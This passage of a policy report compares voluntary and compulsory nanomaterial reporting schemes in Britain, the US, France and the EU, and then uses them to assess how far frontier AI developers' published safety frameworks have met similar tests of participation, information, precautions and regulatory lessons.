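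The register brought in many reports, but much of the information in them was poor. ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety, runs the register and assessed about 52,000 reports from 2013 to 2017. ANSES's *Nanomaterials* (2020) found that 90% of the data on characteristics such as size, surface area and surface charge were unusable, and that only 10% of reports gave correct information on use. The agency blamed the flexibility that the authorities had allowed at the start to help companies with their declarations. Defra and EPA had also welcomed incomplete forms, so voluntary and mandatory schemes shared this weakness.

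Errors also spread along the supply chain. A distributor can enter its supplier's declaration number instead of describing the substance, and the register then imports the supplier's data. This saves the distributor work, but a manufacturer's error can be copied into many of its customers' declarations.

In 2022 the authorities stopped manufacturers and other companies at the top of the supply chain from answering "information unavailable" in some fields. The 90% figure may therefore be out of date, though the ministry thinks it needs several years of data to judge the effect. Its report still gives reasons to doubt the quality of the answers. It reproduces what companies typed after choosing "other" as the type of article that contained their substance, including "Xxxxx", "4675", a single full stop and at least seven misspellings of "non applicable". Some of these are harmless, because a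 face cream or a food additive does not end up in an article, but an answer like "4675" gives no usable information.

Hazard data are the register's largest gap. The annual declaration does not require toxicity tests. The law allows the authorities to demand toxicological, ecotoxicological and exposure data from any company that files a declaration, but according to the ministry's report, they had never done so by January 2026. After thirteen rounds of compulsory reporting, France has therefore not found out whether its companies hold hazard data that they would not volunteer.

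### The European duty to show safe use

The EU's duties go further because they cover safety as well as identity. Since 2020, companies that register a substance under REACH have had to provide specific information on its nanoscale forms to demonstrate that their use is safe for people and the environment. Companies must complete this registration before they can sell the substance in the relevant quantities, and a voluntary reporting scheme has no equivalent requirement.

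The duty does not cover quantities below one tonne. The French threshold is 100 grams, and ANSES pointed out that uses of small amounts are very common. Groups of companies also register together, so officials learn less about which companies handle which materials.

It is also hard to tell how many companies and materials the EU duties have brought in, or what share of the files contains usable hazard data. Agra's *Nanopesticides, l'innovation invisible*, an article in the French farming trade press, mentions a report in which the European Chemicals Agency had difficulty taking stock of the market. The EU duties may have produced more toxicology data than the French register, as their design suggests, but the available figures do not show how much more.

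### Comparing compulsory and voluntary counts

| Scheme | Duty | Count | Hazard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Voluntary Reporting Scheme, 2006–2008 | None | 13 responses | Useful data on two materials, according to officials |
| US Stewardship Program, to December 2008 | None | 29 companies and associations, 58 chemicals, 123 nanomaterials | Very few studies |
| French register, 2025 | Annual declaration above 100 grams | 1,092 organisations, 188 categories of substance | Authorities have never used their power to demand them |
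| US reporting rule, first reports due in 2018 | One report for each form | Not established | Existing information only |
| EU duties, since 2020 | Nano-specific data on registration from one tonne | Not established | Required, but usable share not established |

The French figure of 1,092 organisations is 84 times the number of British responses and 38 times the number of American participants, but neither ratio measures the effect of the law. The French count includes distributors, even if they made or imported nothing. It also dates from 2025, so the industry had 17 more years to grow. Two of EPA's participants were trade associations, for carbon black and synthetic silica, and each counted once however many companies it represented.

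The two schemes also define nanomaterials differently. In France, a substance generally counts if at least half its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions, whereas Defra required two dimensions but accepted sizes up to 200 nanometres. A change of definition could therefore alter the totals even if companies made exactly the same products, and ANSES has studied which substances would enter or leave the register if France adopted the EU's 2022 definition. Much of the French tonnage also consists of old products. Silica, carbon black, titanium dioxide, aluminium oxide and a mixture of cerium and zirconium dioxides account for 99% of the nanomaterial mass that France produces, and industry has sold some of these for decades.

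The French register's 188 categories group substances by chemical identity and ignore most differences in size and coating, so they are more comparable to EPA's 58 chemicals than to its 123 nanomaterials. On that basis, the French register covers about three times as many substances as the American program. Comparing the 188 categories with the 123 nanomaterials would give a ratio of only about one and a half.

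These differences still don't easily explain such a large gap in participation. If nine out of ten French organisations in 2025 were distributors or fell outside the older definitions, 109 would remain, nearly four times the American total in a much smaller economy. Even in the poor first year, the same discount would leave 67. The legal duty very probably brought in companies that a voluntary scheme would have missed, but there is no similar evidence that it brought in more hazard data.

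### The survey of offshore chemicals

A recent British survey shows what can happen when a regulator asks companies for more than they must routinely provide. Suppliers must register chemicals for offshore oil and gas operations before anyone can use or discharge them. Since 2021, they have also had to identify any nanomaterials they deliberately add. Cefas, the British government's marine science agency, handles this information for the UK and the Netherlands.

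In June 2025 Cefas sent suppliers an additional questionnaire at the request of the Dutch mining regulator. Its *Nanomaterial survey on behalf of the State Supervision of Mines (SSM)* (2025) said the questionnaire would go to all suppliers whose registered products contained known or possible nanomaterials. Cefas wanted more evidence on the substances' physical and chemical properties, partly to find nanomaterials that nobody had flagged, and set a deadline of 5 August.

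It is not entirely clear whether suppliers had to answer the survey. Cefas cited the legal duties on registration and said that suppliers might have to generate some missing data to meet those duties. But it named no duty to complete the survey itself and no penalty for ignoring it, and it thanked suppliers in advance for their cooperation. The survey is best described as a request on a subject where companies already had a legal duty.

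In June 2026, Cefas' *Nanomaterial Survey* reported that industry had supplied limited data and had not fully answered many questions. Cefas said it would email the companies concerned and gave them until 1 September 2026 to send the missing information or explain why they could not. It also reminded them that identifying nanomaterials was mandatory for registration.

Supporters of a legal duty can point out that, nearly twenty years after Defra's scheme, companies again neglected a request that carried no penalty. But Cefas needed the survey because four years of compulsory flagging had left gaps. Some suppliers may not have known whether their products met the definition, particularly if they bought the ingredients from someone else. Cefas gave no response rate, so it is impossible to tell whether most companies ignored the survey or most answered it in part.

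### Whether registers are worth their cost

Opponents of compulsory registers object that these registers count materials without showing whether any of them is safe. *Support for 3rd regulatory review on nanomaterials* (2016), a Ricardo Energy & Environment study for the European Commission co-authored by Hansen, illustrates both the objection and the answer to it. The team took 188 materials from the French register and estimated how much of each would escape into air, water, land and waste across Europe. For titanium dioxide, the team estimated 2015 releases to air at 183 tonnes, with an uncertainty factor of seven. If that factor applies in both directions, the true figure could be from about 26 to 1,280 tonnes.

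The initial estimates took no account of toxicity. The team had to look elsewhere for evidence of health effects when it decided which materials deserved priority, and it found no systematic information on environmental effects. Researchers could not tell from the register which materials were dangerous, but it did help them work out where exposure might be high. French public health bodies have used it similarly, for instance to study construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. Exposure is half of a risk assessment, and the half for which a government most needs a broad response from industry, because a few good laboratories can study the hazards of titanium dioxide but cannot find out who is using it.

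The other objection is that reporting burdens small firms. The French website offers a rough indication of the work involved. In the first five months of 2025 it received 13,652 visits, which lasted ten minutes on average, and companies submitted 9,799 declarations:

13,652 × 10 minutes ÷ 9,799 ≈ 14 minutes per declaration.

EPA had assumed that each response to the Basic Program would take 154 hours. The French figure is not equivalent, because it leaves out the time companies spend gathering data before they log in. Still, a distributor who copies a supplier's number has little else to do. A short list of compulsory questions need not be a heavy burden, though the poor quality of the French data suggests that some companies spend too little time answering them.

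Testing costs far more than filling in forms. Matrix Insight's *A Study to support the Impact Assessment of relevant regulatory options* (2014), also for the European Commission, compared six options for nanomaterials under REACH, including legal duties and "soft law" (non-binding communications and resolutions). The researchers scored each option on effectiveness, efficiency and coherence with other policy, and estimated the testing costs it would add to a baseline of €183 million. The study did not assess the merits of a European register, and it noted that national registers had little connection with the information that REACH required.

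| Option | Added testing cost (€ million) | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | −4.6 |
| Soft law | Not estimated | −4.2 |
| Clarify the existing legal requirements | 31 | 5.0 |
| Clarify them and require further tests | 104 | 2.95 |
| Tailor the requirements and reduce some tests | −136 | 2.15 |
| Clarify them and require the most information | 270 | 1.05 |

Soft law scored barely higher than no action, because it would neither clarify nor extend what companies had to do. Clarification scored highest, ahead of the option with the most tests. The three options that clarified the law scored between 1.6 and 1.75 for effectiveness, so most of the difference between their overall scores came from cost and coherence. The scores summarise informed opinion, since Matrix Insight based much of its assessment on expert judgement and interviews. It suspected that frustration with how REACH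 was working had lowered the scores for soft law and no change.

Small firms stood to gain from clearer rules, but the researchers found significant concern that the most demanding option, and to a lesser extent the one with further tests, would make it harder for them to compete. EPA dealt with this by exempting small manufacturers and processors from its 2017 rule. The exemption protects the firms least able to afford the work, but Hansen had thought that small and medium-sized firms might pose the greatest risks. France instead set a threshold of 100 grams for companies of any size, but asked for so little hazard information that even a very small firm could comply without a laboratory.

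## The view that the science was too immature for any scheme to work

Neither France's mandatory reporting scheme nor EPA's voluntary Stewardship Program produced much hazard data. Immature science could explain both results. A reporting scheme can only collect information that somebody already has, and around 2008 hardly anybody had reliable toxicity results for nanomaterials. On this view, better incentives would have brought Defra and EPA more forms, and a legal duty would have brought even more, but most companies would have left the hazard section blank.

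### The case that companies had little to withhold

Before Defra's scheme opened, several respondents to its 2006 consultation said that scientists had not yet developed many of the techniques needed to measure and describe nanomaterials. Laboratories had no common standard for many of the techniques they did use, so Defra would find it hard to check or compare the data. Two respondents doubted that all the data on Defra's list were relevant to nanomaterials, and four thought a two-year scheme was too short because understanding of the risks was at such an early stage.

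Defra had promised not to ask for animal tests, but it also thought that non-animal tests were not validated well enough to be used alone. A company that did not already have a toxicity study therefore had no obvious way to produce a convincing one, unless it chose to run animal tests.

EPA met the same difficulty in September 2007, when it asked a panel of experts which properties of a nanomaterial companies should describe. Several panellists thought nearly all of them mattered somewhat, and some wanted EPA to collect as much information as it could. Others preferred to focus on the properties most likely to cause an effect, since tests cost money and might reveal little. The panel could not settle the disagreement without knowing which properties made a material harmful, which was what EPA hoped to find out.

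The results fit this account. Participants in the Basic Program were willing to describe their materials, uses and precautions, but very few submissions included studies of toxicity or fate. Companies willing to share that much would probably have sent more toxicity studies if they had had them. The inference is weaker for companies that did not take part, because those with alarming results had the strongest reason to stay out. Most of the missing hazard data probably did not exist, but a few worrying studies may have gone unreported.

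### The circular argument over evidence and compulsion

In August 2006, Defra gave the lack of evidence as its reason for keeping the scheme voluntary. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. The government needs evidence before it creates regulation, and it does not have enough to justify compulsory reporting.
2. It will get the evidence from public research, with support from the data that companies report.
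3. Companies may decide for themselves whether to report.

If companies don't share the evidence they hold, the case for compelling them is no stronger than before. The argument is only partly circular, because Defra expected most of the evidence to come from research. But the two national academies had complained two months earlier that the directed research programme they wanted still did not exist. Defra also promised to act as fast as it could if it became apparent during the two years that additional controls were needed, but a lack of reports from industry could not reveal that need.

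Shudtz had described a similar circle in American law, where EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could order tests.

Defra's argument has a weak point in its first step, which treats a duty to report as if it required the same evidence as a restriction on sale. The evidence a government needs should depend on how much a measure costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a material brings benefits worth 100 a year and would do 1,000 of damage a year if it turned out to be hazardous. A ban makes sense only if the probability of a hazard exceeds

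100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%.

Now suppose that a reporting duty costs 1 and would let officials prevent a tenth of the damage, because they would know which workers to protect. The duty is worthwhile if the probability exceeds

1 ÷ 100 = 1%.

A suspicion can therefore justify a questionnaire even when it is too weak to justify a ban. Several respondents made a simpler version of this point, telling Defra that a mandatory scheme would add little cost. Defra replied that a voluntary scheme would not delay data collection. Speed was a fair reason to start with a voluntary scheme, but Defra could have drafted a mandatory one in the meantime.

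### Three ways out, and what each costs

If governments pay for the research themselves, they need no company's consent and can publish the results, but taxpayers bear the cost of checking private products. The British project on cerium oxide and zinc oxide cost £3.7 million. At that rate, studying the OECD's 14 priority materials would have cost about £26 million, for ecological effects alone. EPA's research office limited its first in-house studies to seven materials and hoped eventually to predict the behaviour of the rest, because testing every variant of even those seven would have taken too many resources. Public research also still depends partly on company reporting, because researchers need to know what companies are selling before they can choose what to test.

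A duty to test moves the cost to the companies that profit from the material. Matrix Insight estimated that the added testing under REACH would cost hundreds of millions of euros for the most demanding option. The duty also works badly if the tests are unreliable, because companies then pay for tests, and laboratories use animals in them, without getting results that anyone can interpret.

Regulators can set precautionary limits without toxicity data. The temporary ban on environmental release that civil society groups wanted from Defra would have given companies a strong reason to help develop ways of judging the risk. It would also have kept harmless, useful materials off the market for the decades that work turned out to take.

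EPA was already placing milder limits on nanotubes and other materials that counted as new chemicals. It reviewed more than fifty notices for such materials between January 2005 and January 2009. Where it thought necessary, it restricted uses, required gloves and respirators, limited environmental releases or ordered tests. Nanoscale titanium dioxide did not go through this review because it counted as an existing chemical. Officials did not know enough to fully assess the risks of either nanotubes or nanoscale titanium dioxide. EPA could therefore impose precautions despite the immature science, and a material's legal category largely determined whether it did.

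### The OECD testing programme

In November 2007, the OECD launched the largest attempt to produce the missing data, a programme in which governments and other participants pooled their expertise to test a set of manufactured nanomaterials. A lead sponsor took responsibility for all the testing of a material, while co-sponsors did some of it and contributors supplied data or samples. In EPA's list of sponsors for October 2008, Japan and the United States led on fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules) and nanotubes, South Korea and the United States on silver, and Germany on titanium dioxide. Carbon black, aluminium oxide, polystyrene and nanoclays had contributors but no lead sponsor.

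The OECD published its results in 2015, in 11 dossiers. They cover ten of the 14 materials on its 2008 list, plus gold. The other four are iron, carbon black, aluminium oxide and polystyrene, three of which had no lead sponsor in 2008. Sponsorship was voluntary for governments, and it left gaps much as voluntary participation had among companies.

The head of the OECD's chemical safety division said the public should feel confident that experts now knew better how to assess nanomaterials. The OECD concluded that the ordinary test guidelines were suitable for nanomaterials in most cases. After a preliminary version of this finding in 2012, Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, said it agreed that there was no "nano effect" and argued against new legislation for nanomaterials. But a suitable test can still show that a material is toxic, so the finding was not evidence about whether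 nanomaterials were safe.

Hansen, Hjorth and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Analysis of the Environmental Dossiers from the OECD Sponsorship Programme*, examined the environmental studies one by one and disputed even the narrower conclusion. Most of the studies were not designed to check whether the guidelines worked. Laboratories usually applied the guidelines unchanged and recorded little about how the tests had performed. Some of the few that did discuss this called for changes. One group concluded that the guideline for measuring how a chemical sticks to soil could not be used for its titanium dioxide particles.

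The quality of the data was also poor. Only 21% of these studies had the top grade on the four-point reliability scale that regulators use, and 23% had the next. In the dossier on single-walled nanotubes, the physical measurements covered two products but the ecological tests covered eight, so nobody could connect the shape of the tubes with their effects for most of the products. The prevailing explanation is that silver harms aquatic life mainly by releasing ions, but only 19% of the 42 ecological studies on silver investigated this. The OECD had told sponsors to explain why they had left out a test, but Hansen and colleagues found no such explanation in any dossier.

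Campaigners reached a similar conclusion from a broader range of data. ECOS's *11,500-page OECD dossiers on 11 nanomaterials are of “Little to No Value”* (2017) announced a study that ECOS and two other environmental organisations commissioned from the Institute of Occupational Medicine in Singapore. The institute screened all the dossiers and analysed the toxicity data on fullerenes, single-walled nanotubes and zinc oxide in detail. It found most of the information of little or no use for regulatory risk assessment. The organisations that paid for the study wanted stricter rules, but its findings agree with Hansen and colleagues' on the main point.

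In the OECD's defence, it attached a disclaimer to each dossier warning readers not to use the data to determine risks. It also later reviewed how far the non-animal tests in the dossiers were applicable to nanomaterials, and what their limitations were, in *Evaluation of in vitro methods for human hazard assessment*. Sponsors would have learned more if they had designed the original experiments to find out whether the tests suited nanomaterials.

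This history supports the argument from immature science, because a small firm in 2007 could hardly have produced data that governments with national laboratories failed to produce in seven years. But some of the programme's failures had nothing to do with the state of the science. Fewer than half of the ecological studies on nanotubes reported the acidity of the water, which any laboratory can measure. Sending the same batch to every laboratory also takes organisation and money rather than a scientific advance. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommended a new programme with clear goals, direct funding for qualified laboratories, and trials in which several laboratories test identical samples.

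### Test methods that arrived after the schemes had closed

The OECD eventually adapted its test guidelines for nanomaterials. Its *Towards tailored safety testing methods for nanomaterials* lists those finished by September 2023, and National Law Review's *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials* (2026) reports two more.

| What the method measures | New or updated guideline |
|---|---|
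| How well particles stay dispersed in water | 2017 |
| Toxicity of inhaled substances over 28 and 90 days | 2018 |
| Surface area for a given volume | June 2022 |
| Particle size, including the length of fibres | June 2022 |
| Tendency to repel water | July 2023 |
| Dustiness of powders | July 2026 |
| Solubility and dissolution rate | July 2026 |

The first of these appeared nine years after the British scheme closed. Progress sped up after 2017, when Germany asked the European Commission for money and political support to adapt the guidelines. The resulting network, the Malta Initiative, prompted the EU to fund work on 13 guidelines, guidance documents and study reports.

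The dissolution method shows how long a single guideline can take. According to OECD's *Draft Test Guideline on Determination of the Solubility and Dissolution Rate* (2025), the United States proposed the work in 2013 and the OECD added it to its plan in 2014. Austria and Germany later took the lead. The OECD consulted the public in autumn 2025 and published the method the following July, 13 years after the proposal. Part of the delay comes from the procedure. Experts draft a method, check that other laboratories can reproduce its results, and get national coordinators to agree to it. In return, member countries must accept each other's data from the method, so a company need not repeat the test in every market.

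### What scientists know about nanotubes and nanosilver

Scientists have not found a hazard that all nanomaterials share. In their 2025 review, *25 years of research and regulation*, Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues reported that nanoparticles of metals and metal oxides are sometimes, but not always, more toxic than larger particles of the same substance. Some nanoparticles can also pass from the lungs into the blood, or from the nose to the brain, and so may harm organs far from where they entered the body.

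The suspicion behind the Edinburgh experiment has grown stronger for some types of carbon nanotube. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one long, stiff type of multiwalled nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It considered the evidence on other nanotubes insufficient to classify them. A regulator therefore needs to know a nanotube's length and shape as well as its chemical name. The OECD's size guideline now covers fibre length, but the only available way to measure it is still to analyse electron microscope images. Nanotubes are also hard to trace in living things, and the Nanotechnology Industries Association notes that the OECD's 2025 guidance on accumulation in fish still has limitations for carbon materials.

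The toxicity of silver nanoparticles depends largely on how quickly they release ions, which varies with their size, their coating and the water around them. Until July 2026, laboratories had no OECD test guideline for measuring that rate. Two studies could therefore disagree because their particles had dissolved at different speeds, and readers could not always tell that this was the reason.

Large gaps remain in the methods for testing nanomaterials. The OECD surveyed governments in 2024, and most of the respondents (14 countries and the EU) said that the guidelines did not cover every area they needed. According to OECD (2025), the areas needing more work included health effects, exposure, and what happens to nanomaterials in the environment. Rasmussen and colleagues also report a shortage of standard reference samples and of tools for measuring nanomaterials in complex mixtures such as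 food or soil. The Malta Initiative (2024) keeps a separate list of needs that no current OECD project addresses. A government that had waited for complete test methods before setting up a scheme would still not have one, twenty years after Defra's consultation.

### Whether the voluntary schemes prepared the way for law

Defenders of voluntary schemes can accept all this and still say the schemes were useful. According to the stepping-stone argument, officials use a voluntary scheme to learn what to ask and whom to ask, and can then write a better binding rule. Fiorino similarly said that voluntary initiatives could prepare the ground for regulation.

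EPA's interim report is the best evidence for testing this view. The lessons EPA drew about structuring a request probably helped with the 2017 rule, which requires much the same information. Discovering companies that had overlooked their legal notices was a more immediate benefit, though it came from enforcing an existing law.

Other claims are weaker. EPA expected the program to support its reviews of new chemicals, but it already had experience with more than fifty nanoscale materials from those reviews, in which it could require tests. EPA also said that information on laboratory materials had contributed to its research strategy, but it says it chose its seven materials based on their use in products, the needs of its offices, research at other agencies and the OECD's list. The program may have helped EPA learn about the materials' use in products, but EPA does not mention the program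 there.

The program's contribution to the OECD's work was also modest. The OECD had launched its testing programme two months before the Stewardship Program opened, and the four In-Depth companies had not started any tests by January 2009. EPA did take the overlap between its submissions and the OECD's list as a sign that the OECD had chosen relevant materials. Hansen and colleagues found that the data in the OECD dossiers often repeated what scientists knew in 2007, or came from published papers and from files that manufacturers had submitted under EU law. They do not mention the voluntary schemes as a source.

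EPA also reported finding no submission that warranted action to prevent an unreasonable risk. It had so few toxicity studies to examine that it could have missed a serious hazard, so this finding is weak evidence that the materials were safe.

The stepping-stone argument therefore holds better for reporting than for hazard data. Even for reporting, it took eight years to get from the voluntary program to the rule, and companies had submitted only 90 notifications under the rule by May 2025, according to Bergeson and Hutton. The low total need not mean that companies ignored the rule, because it exempts materials they have already reported as new chemicals and those without unique or novel properties. The voluntary program had also exposed a lack of toxicity data, but the rule it led to did not require companies to produce any.

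### What companies could have reported without new science

Immature science is a good excuse for not knowing whether a powder is toxic, but the companies that stayed out of EPA's scheme did not need a better toxicity test to tell the regulator that they made the powder, how many tonnes they shipped, what customers used it for and whether their staff wore respirators. Most of the scheme's participants had answered questions of this kind.

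The line between the two kinds of information is less clear for a material's identity. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that the same powder can fall inside or outside a definition of nanomaterial depending on which dimension of its particles a laboratory measures. A firm that bought the powder in 2007 might not have known whether it qualified, but it could still have given officials the trade name, quantity and supplier and let them determine that.

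Companies had commercial reasons not to disclose how nanomaterials were used. Several respondents told Defra that intellectual property would be an especially sensitive issue for information about uses. Progress in toxicology would not have removed these concerns, which call for better protection of secrets or a stronger duty to report.

Companies could also have taken precautions without hazard data. Several respondents suggested that participants in Defra's scheme should agree to basic measures to reduce exposure at work, limit releases to the environment and manage waste properly. Defra welcomed the support for good practice but left industry to develop and adopt it. Such a commitment would have protected some workers even if companies had submitted no toxicity data.

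Defra could also have learned more from the fields companies left empty, which might mean either that a company had no study or that it was withholding one. Defra had asked companies to indicate withheld data, and they could just as easily have stated that they had never tested a material. Such statements from the whole industry would have shown public researchers where knowledge was most lacking, and a legal duty to make them would have required no toxicology. Defra had 13 responses, far too few to identify those gaps.

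## Whether AI developers take part where nanomaterial companies did not

By December 2008, EPA's Stewardship Program had 29 participants, and only four had promised new tests. Frontier AI developers look much more willing to take part. Most of the best-known developers have published a safety framework, and some have let government specialists test a system before its release. Whether this makes the nanomaterial record a poor guide to AI depends on what the developers have agreed to do.

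### What scholars have drawn from nanotechnology for AI

Much of the published comparison comes from researchers at Arizona State University who study soft law. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) describes a set of articles that examine how soft law worked for older technologies to find lessons for AI. Diana Bowman, a law professor at the university, contributed the one on nanotechnology. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) then looks across all four fields for the factors that led organisations to put soft law programmes into practice.

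Marchant called the record of these case studies "really mixed" in a 2021 podcast from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. Gutierrez said that the successful programmes had relied on one of three incentives: companies expected a law if they ignored the programme, hoped it would prevent a law, or stood to gain something themselves, such as a better reputation or some protection in court.

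Marchant also recalled a private meeting with US federal agencies, about 15 years earlier, on how to regulate nanotechnology. Every agency said it would have to rely mainly on soft law for the next decade because it needed definitions and measurement methods before it could write rules. The forecast was good, since EPA's reporting rule came out in 2017. Marchant said he saw "the exact same thing" in AI.

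*Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest treatment, with one chapter on nanotechnology and another on AI. It draws lessons from both for quantum computing but does not apply the lessons of one to the other. It covers the British and American reporting schemes briefly, quoting Bowman's judgement that voluntary calls for data "failed to achieve their objectives". Marchant and colleagues think international bodies had more influence. The International Organization for Standardization's nanotechnology committee, for example, had published 110 standards by 2024 and was working on another 26.

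Their main lesson from AI is closer to the concerns of Defra and EPA. They argue that voluntary measures may help a company manage its own risks but will not earn public trust unless some form of reporting shows that the company is carrying them out. Their model for this reporting is an American law that requires listed companies to promptly disclose material changes in their finances. They base this conclusion on the experience of AI companies and do not use the nanomaterial schemes as evidence.

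Andrew Maynard, who advised the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, and Sean Dudley drew a different lesson in The Conversation. They argue that nanotechnology did well because its supporters involved campaigners, social scientists and other outsiders early on, whereas American politicians have consulted mainly chief executives and technical experts about AI. This may be right about public acceptance, but it does not help to explain the reporting schemes, which they do not mention. Few companies took part in those schemes, even though Defra and EPA both consulted widely.

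Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, see insurers as early regulators of both technologies, but their own example suggests some caution. In 2010 Lexington, an American insurer, launched a policy for companies whose main business was making nanomaterials. It no longer seems to offer the policy, perhaps because nobody needed it. Tournas and Bowman also found no insurance scheme among the 634 soft law programmes for AI in the university's database.

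The World Economic Forum (2017) published five lessons from nanotechnology for newer fields. One came from a Greenpeace campaigner who regretted worrying about the technology as a whole instead of working out which parts were dangerous, and thought this had wasted about ten years. AI safety frameworks partly avoid this mistake, because each lists particular dangerous capabilities.

None of these works compares AI safety frameworks with what happened to the reporting schemes, so the comparison below is an inference from the two records. It uses the four tests that EPA's advisory committee proposed in 2005: participation, the information participants generate, the adequacy of their precautions, and lessons for regulation.

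### How many developers have published a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to define in its framework the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later.

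Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted 12 companies with a published framework. All 12 had signed the commitments:

12 ÷ 20 = 60%.

Ten months after the deadline, the count still did not include the other eight signatories, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu, so signing was a poor predictor of whether a company would do even the first and easiest thing it had promised.

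The percentage depends on which companies are counted, as it did for EPA, but it doesn't change much. Two important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed. If they count as companies that should have published a framework, the share falls to 12 of 22, or 55%. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, rated eight leading developers in December 2025, and five of them, or 63%, had published a framework.

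AI developers therefore do much better on the first test. Fewer than one in five of the organisations that EPA approached joined its program, while by any of these counts more than half of the relevant AI developers have published a framework. Counting companies also understates how much of the important activity the frameworks cover, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have built many of the most capable systems, are among the 12.

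### What independent ratings of the frameworks found

The second test concerns the amount and quality of the information. Several groups have scored either the frameworks or the companies' conduct.

| Rating | What it covers | Method | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 frameworks | 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries | From 8% to 35% |
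| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Eight companies | Experts graded evidence on six areas of safety | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, about D for the other five |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025 | 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House from 2023 | Points for publicly disclosed conduct on eight commitments | 83% for OpenAI, and a little over half on average |

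Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* comes closest to a study of whether companies kept their promises, because it compares what they promised with what they showed they had done. The other two ratings either assess promises and practice together or assess promises alone. The percentages are on different scales, so OpenAI's 83% for keeping fairly general commitments does not contradict a best score of 35% for the content of a framework.

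Developers may score low because the raters ask for too much. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries with long records of accidents, and a developer can reasonably reply that nobody knows how to estimate the probability that a three-month-old system will cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute also wants much stricter control of AI than most developers do.

Stelling and colleagues have a good answer to part of this objection. They calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks, 17 points more than the best company scored. Immature science may explain the 48 points that would still be missing, but it cannot explain the 17-point gap, because competitors had already written down the methods needed to close it.

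AI companies also measure different things. According to Marchant and colleagues, OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, sorted risks into four categories, such as cybersecurity and persuasion, and graded each from low to critical. Anthropic's, from September 2023, had four tiers loosely modelled on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Neither developer built its framework on the voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. Microsoft promised to implement the NIST framework, while IBM studied its existing practices and concluded that they already matched it. Makers of nanomaterials had faced a similar choice between codes with different requirements.

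The test results were also hard to compare. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly tested their models against different benchmarks for responsible AI, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Respondents to Defra's consultation had raised the same problem with nanoparticles.

The frameworks contain little hazard data. Companies publish most of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new systems, and these contain much more evidence about hazards than the Basic Program received. A single card may describe tests on biological weapons, hacking and deception. AI developers therefore publish enough evidence, but its quality is hard to judge without common methods.

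### What outsiders can check

EPA never found out whether the precautions companies described to it were adequate. Outsiders who study AI safety frameworks have a similar problem, though they can check more for themselves than EPA could.

Anyone can check whether a framework defines its thresholds, names the decision-maker, and sets out what happens if a system crosses a threshold. Anyone can also check whether a release came with a system card. Researchers can buy access to the released system and try to get past its filters, so they can test one of the most important safeguards without the developer's help. A toxicologist could similarly buy a sunscreen and study its particles, but this would not show whether the factory's ventilation worked.

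Much of what developers promise in a framework happens inside the company. Outsiders cannot see how well a developer protects its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system and would let a thief run a copy. The 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 scored zero. The study scored public disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company's security was weak. A company may have good reason to keep its defences secret from thieves. The Cardiff team had the same difficulty with British nanomaterial companies.

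Outsiders also can't easily tell how much effort a developer put into its tests. Suppose a system solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with simple instructions and 60% after a month of work on better tools, and the threshold is 50%. A company that stops after the first attempt can truthfully report a result below the threshold. To judge how much that result means, a reader would need to know the instructions, the tools and the hours spent, but a full account of them might help people misuse the system.

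Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that voluntary measures often use language too vague to measure compliance. He suggested several indirect ways to enforce such measures, including insurance conditions, certification and laws against deceptive business practices. Those laws give a published framework some force that a submission to EPA lacked, because a company that tells its customers one thing and does another may be deceiving them. They also give the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. In the 2021 podcast, Marchant said that only about a third of the AI programmes in the university's database had any mechanism for implementation or enforcement.

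### What governments have taken from the frameworks

The fourth test was what a regulator could learn. According to *Soft Law and Nanotechnology* (2012), one of EPA's main goals was a "firmer scientific foundation for regulatory decisions". EPA mostly learned how to ask for information, which it used in its 2017 rule.

Governments have learned faster from AI companies than they did from nanomaterial companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law, both from 2025, call for the largest developers to write their own safety frameworks. California's law came two years after Anthropic published its policy. In both cases, officials borrowed the form of the document, including its focus on severe risks and its link between test results and safeguards.

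This is a success by the committee's test, but a limited one. A legislator can copy the requirement to set a threshold, but deciding where to set it requires evidence about how test scores relate to harm outside the laboratory, and a framework provides little of that evidence.

Defra and EPA designed their own forms, even if they consulted industry first, whereas AI developers wrote the first safety frameworks themselves. Lawmakers who build on those frameworks therefore inherit the developers' choice of which dangers to include. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes a similar reliance on industry earlier, with Google still recommending self-regulation and joint regulation in 2019 and calls for more formal rules beginning only around 2020.

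### Where AI resembles nanomaterials and where it differs

Nanomaterial companies and AI developers both know more about their products than governments do, sell them before anyone has settled how to test them, and have trade secrets to protect. Some differences between the two industries are reasons to expect more participation from AI developers, and others are reasons to expect less.

| Feature | Nanomaterials around 2008 | Frontier AI | Effect on a voluntary scheme for AI |
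|---|---|---|---|
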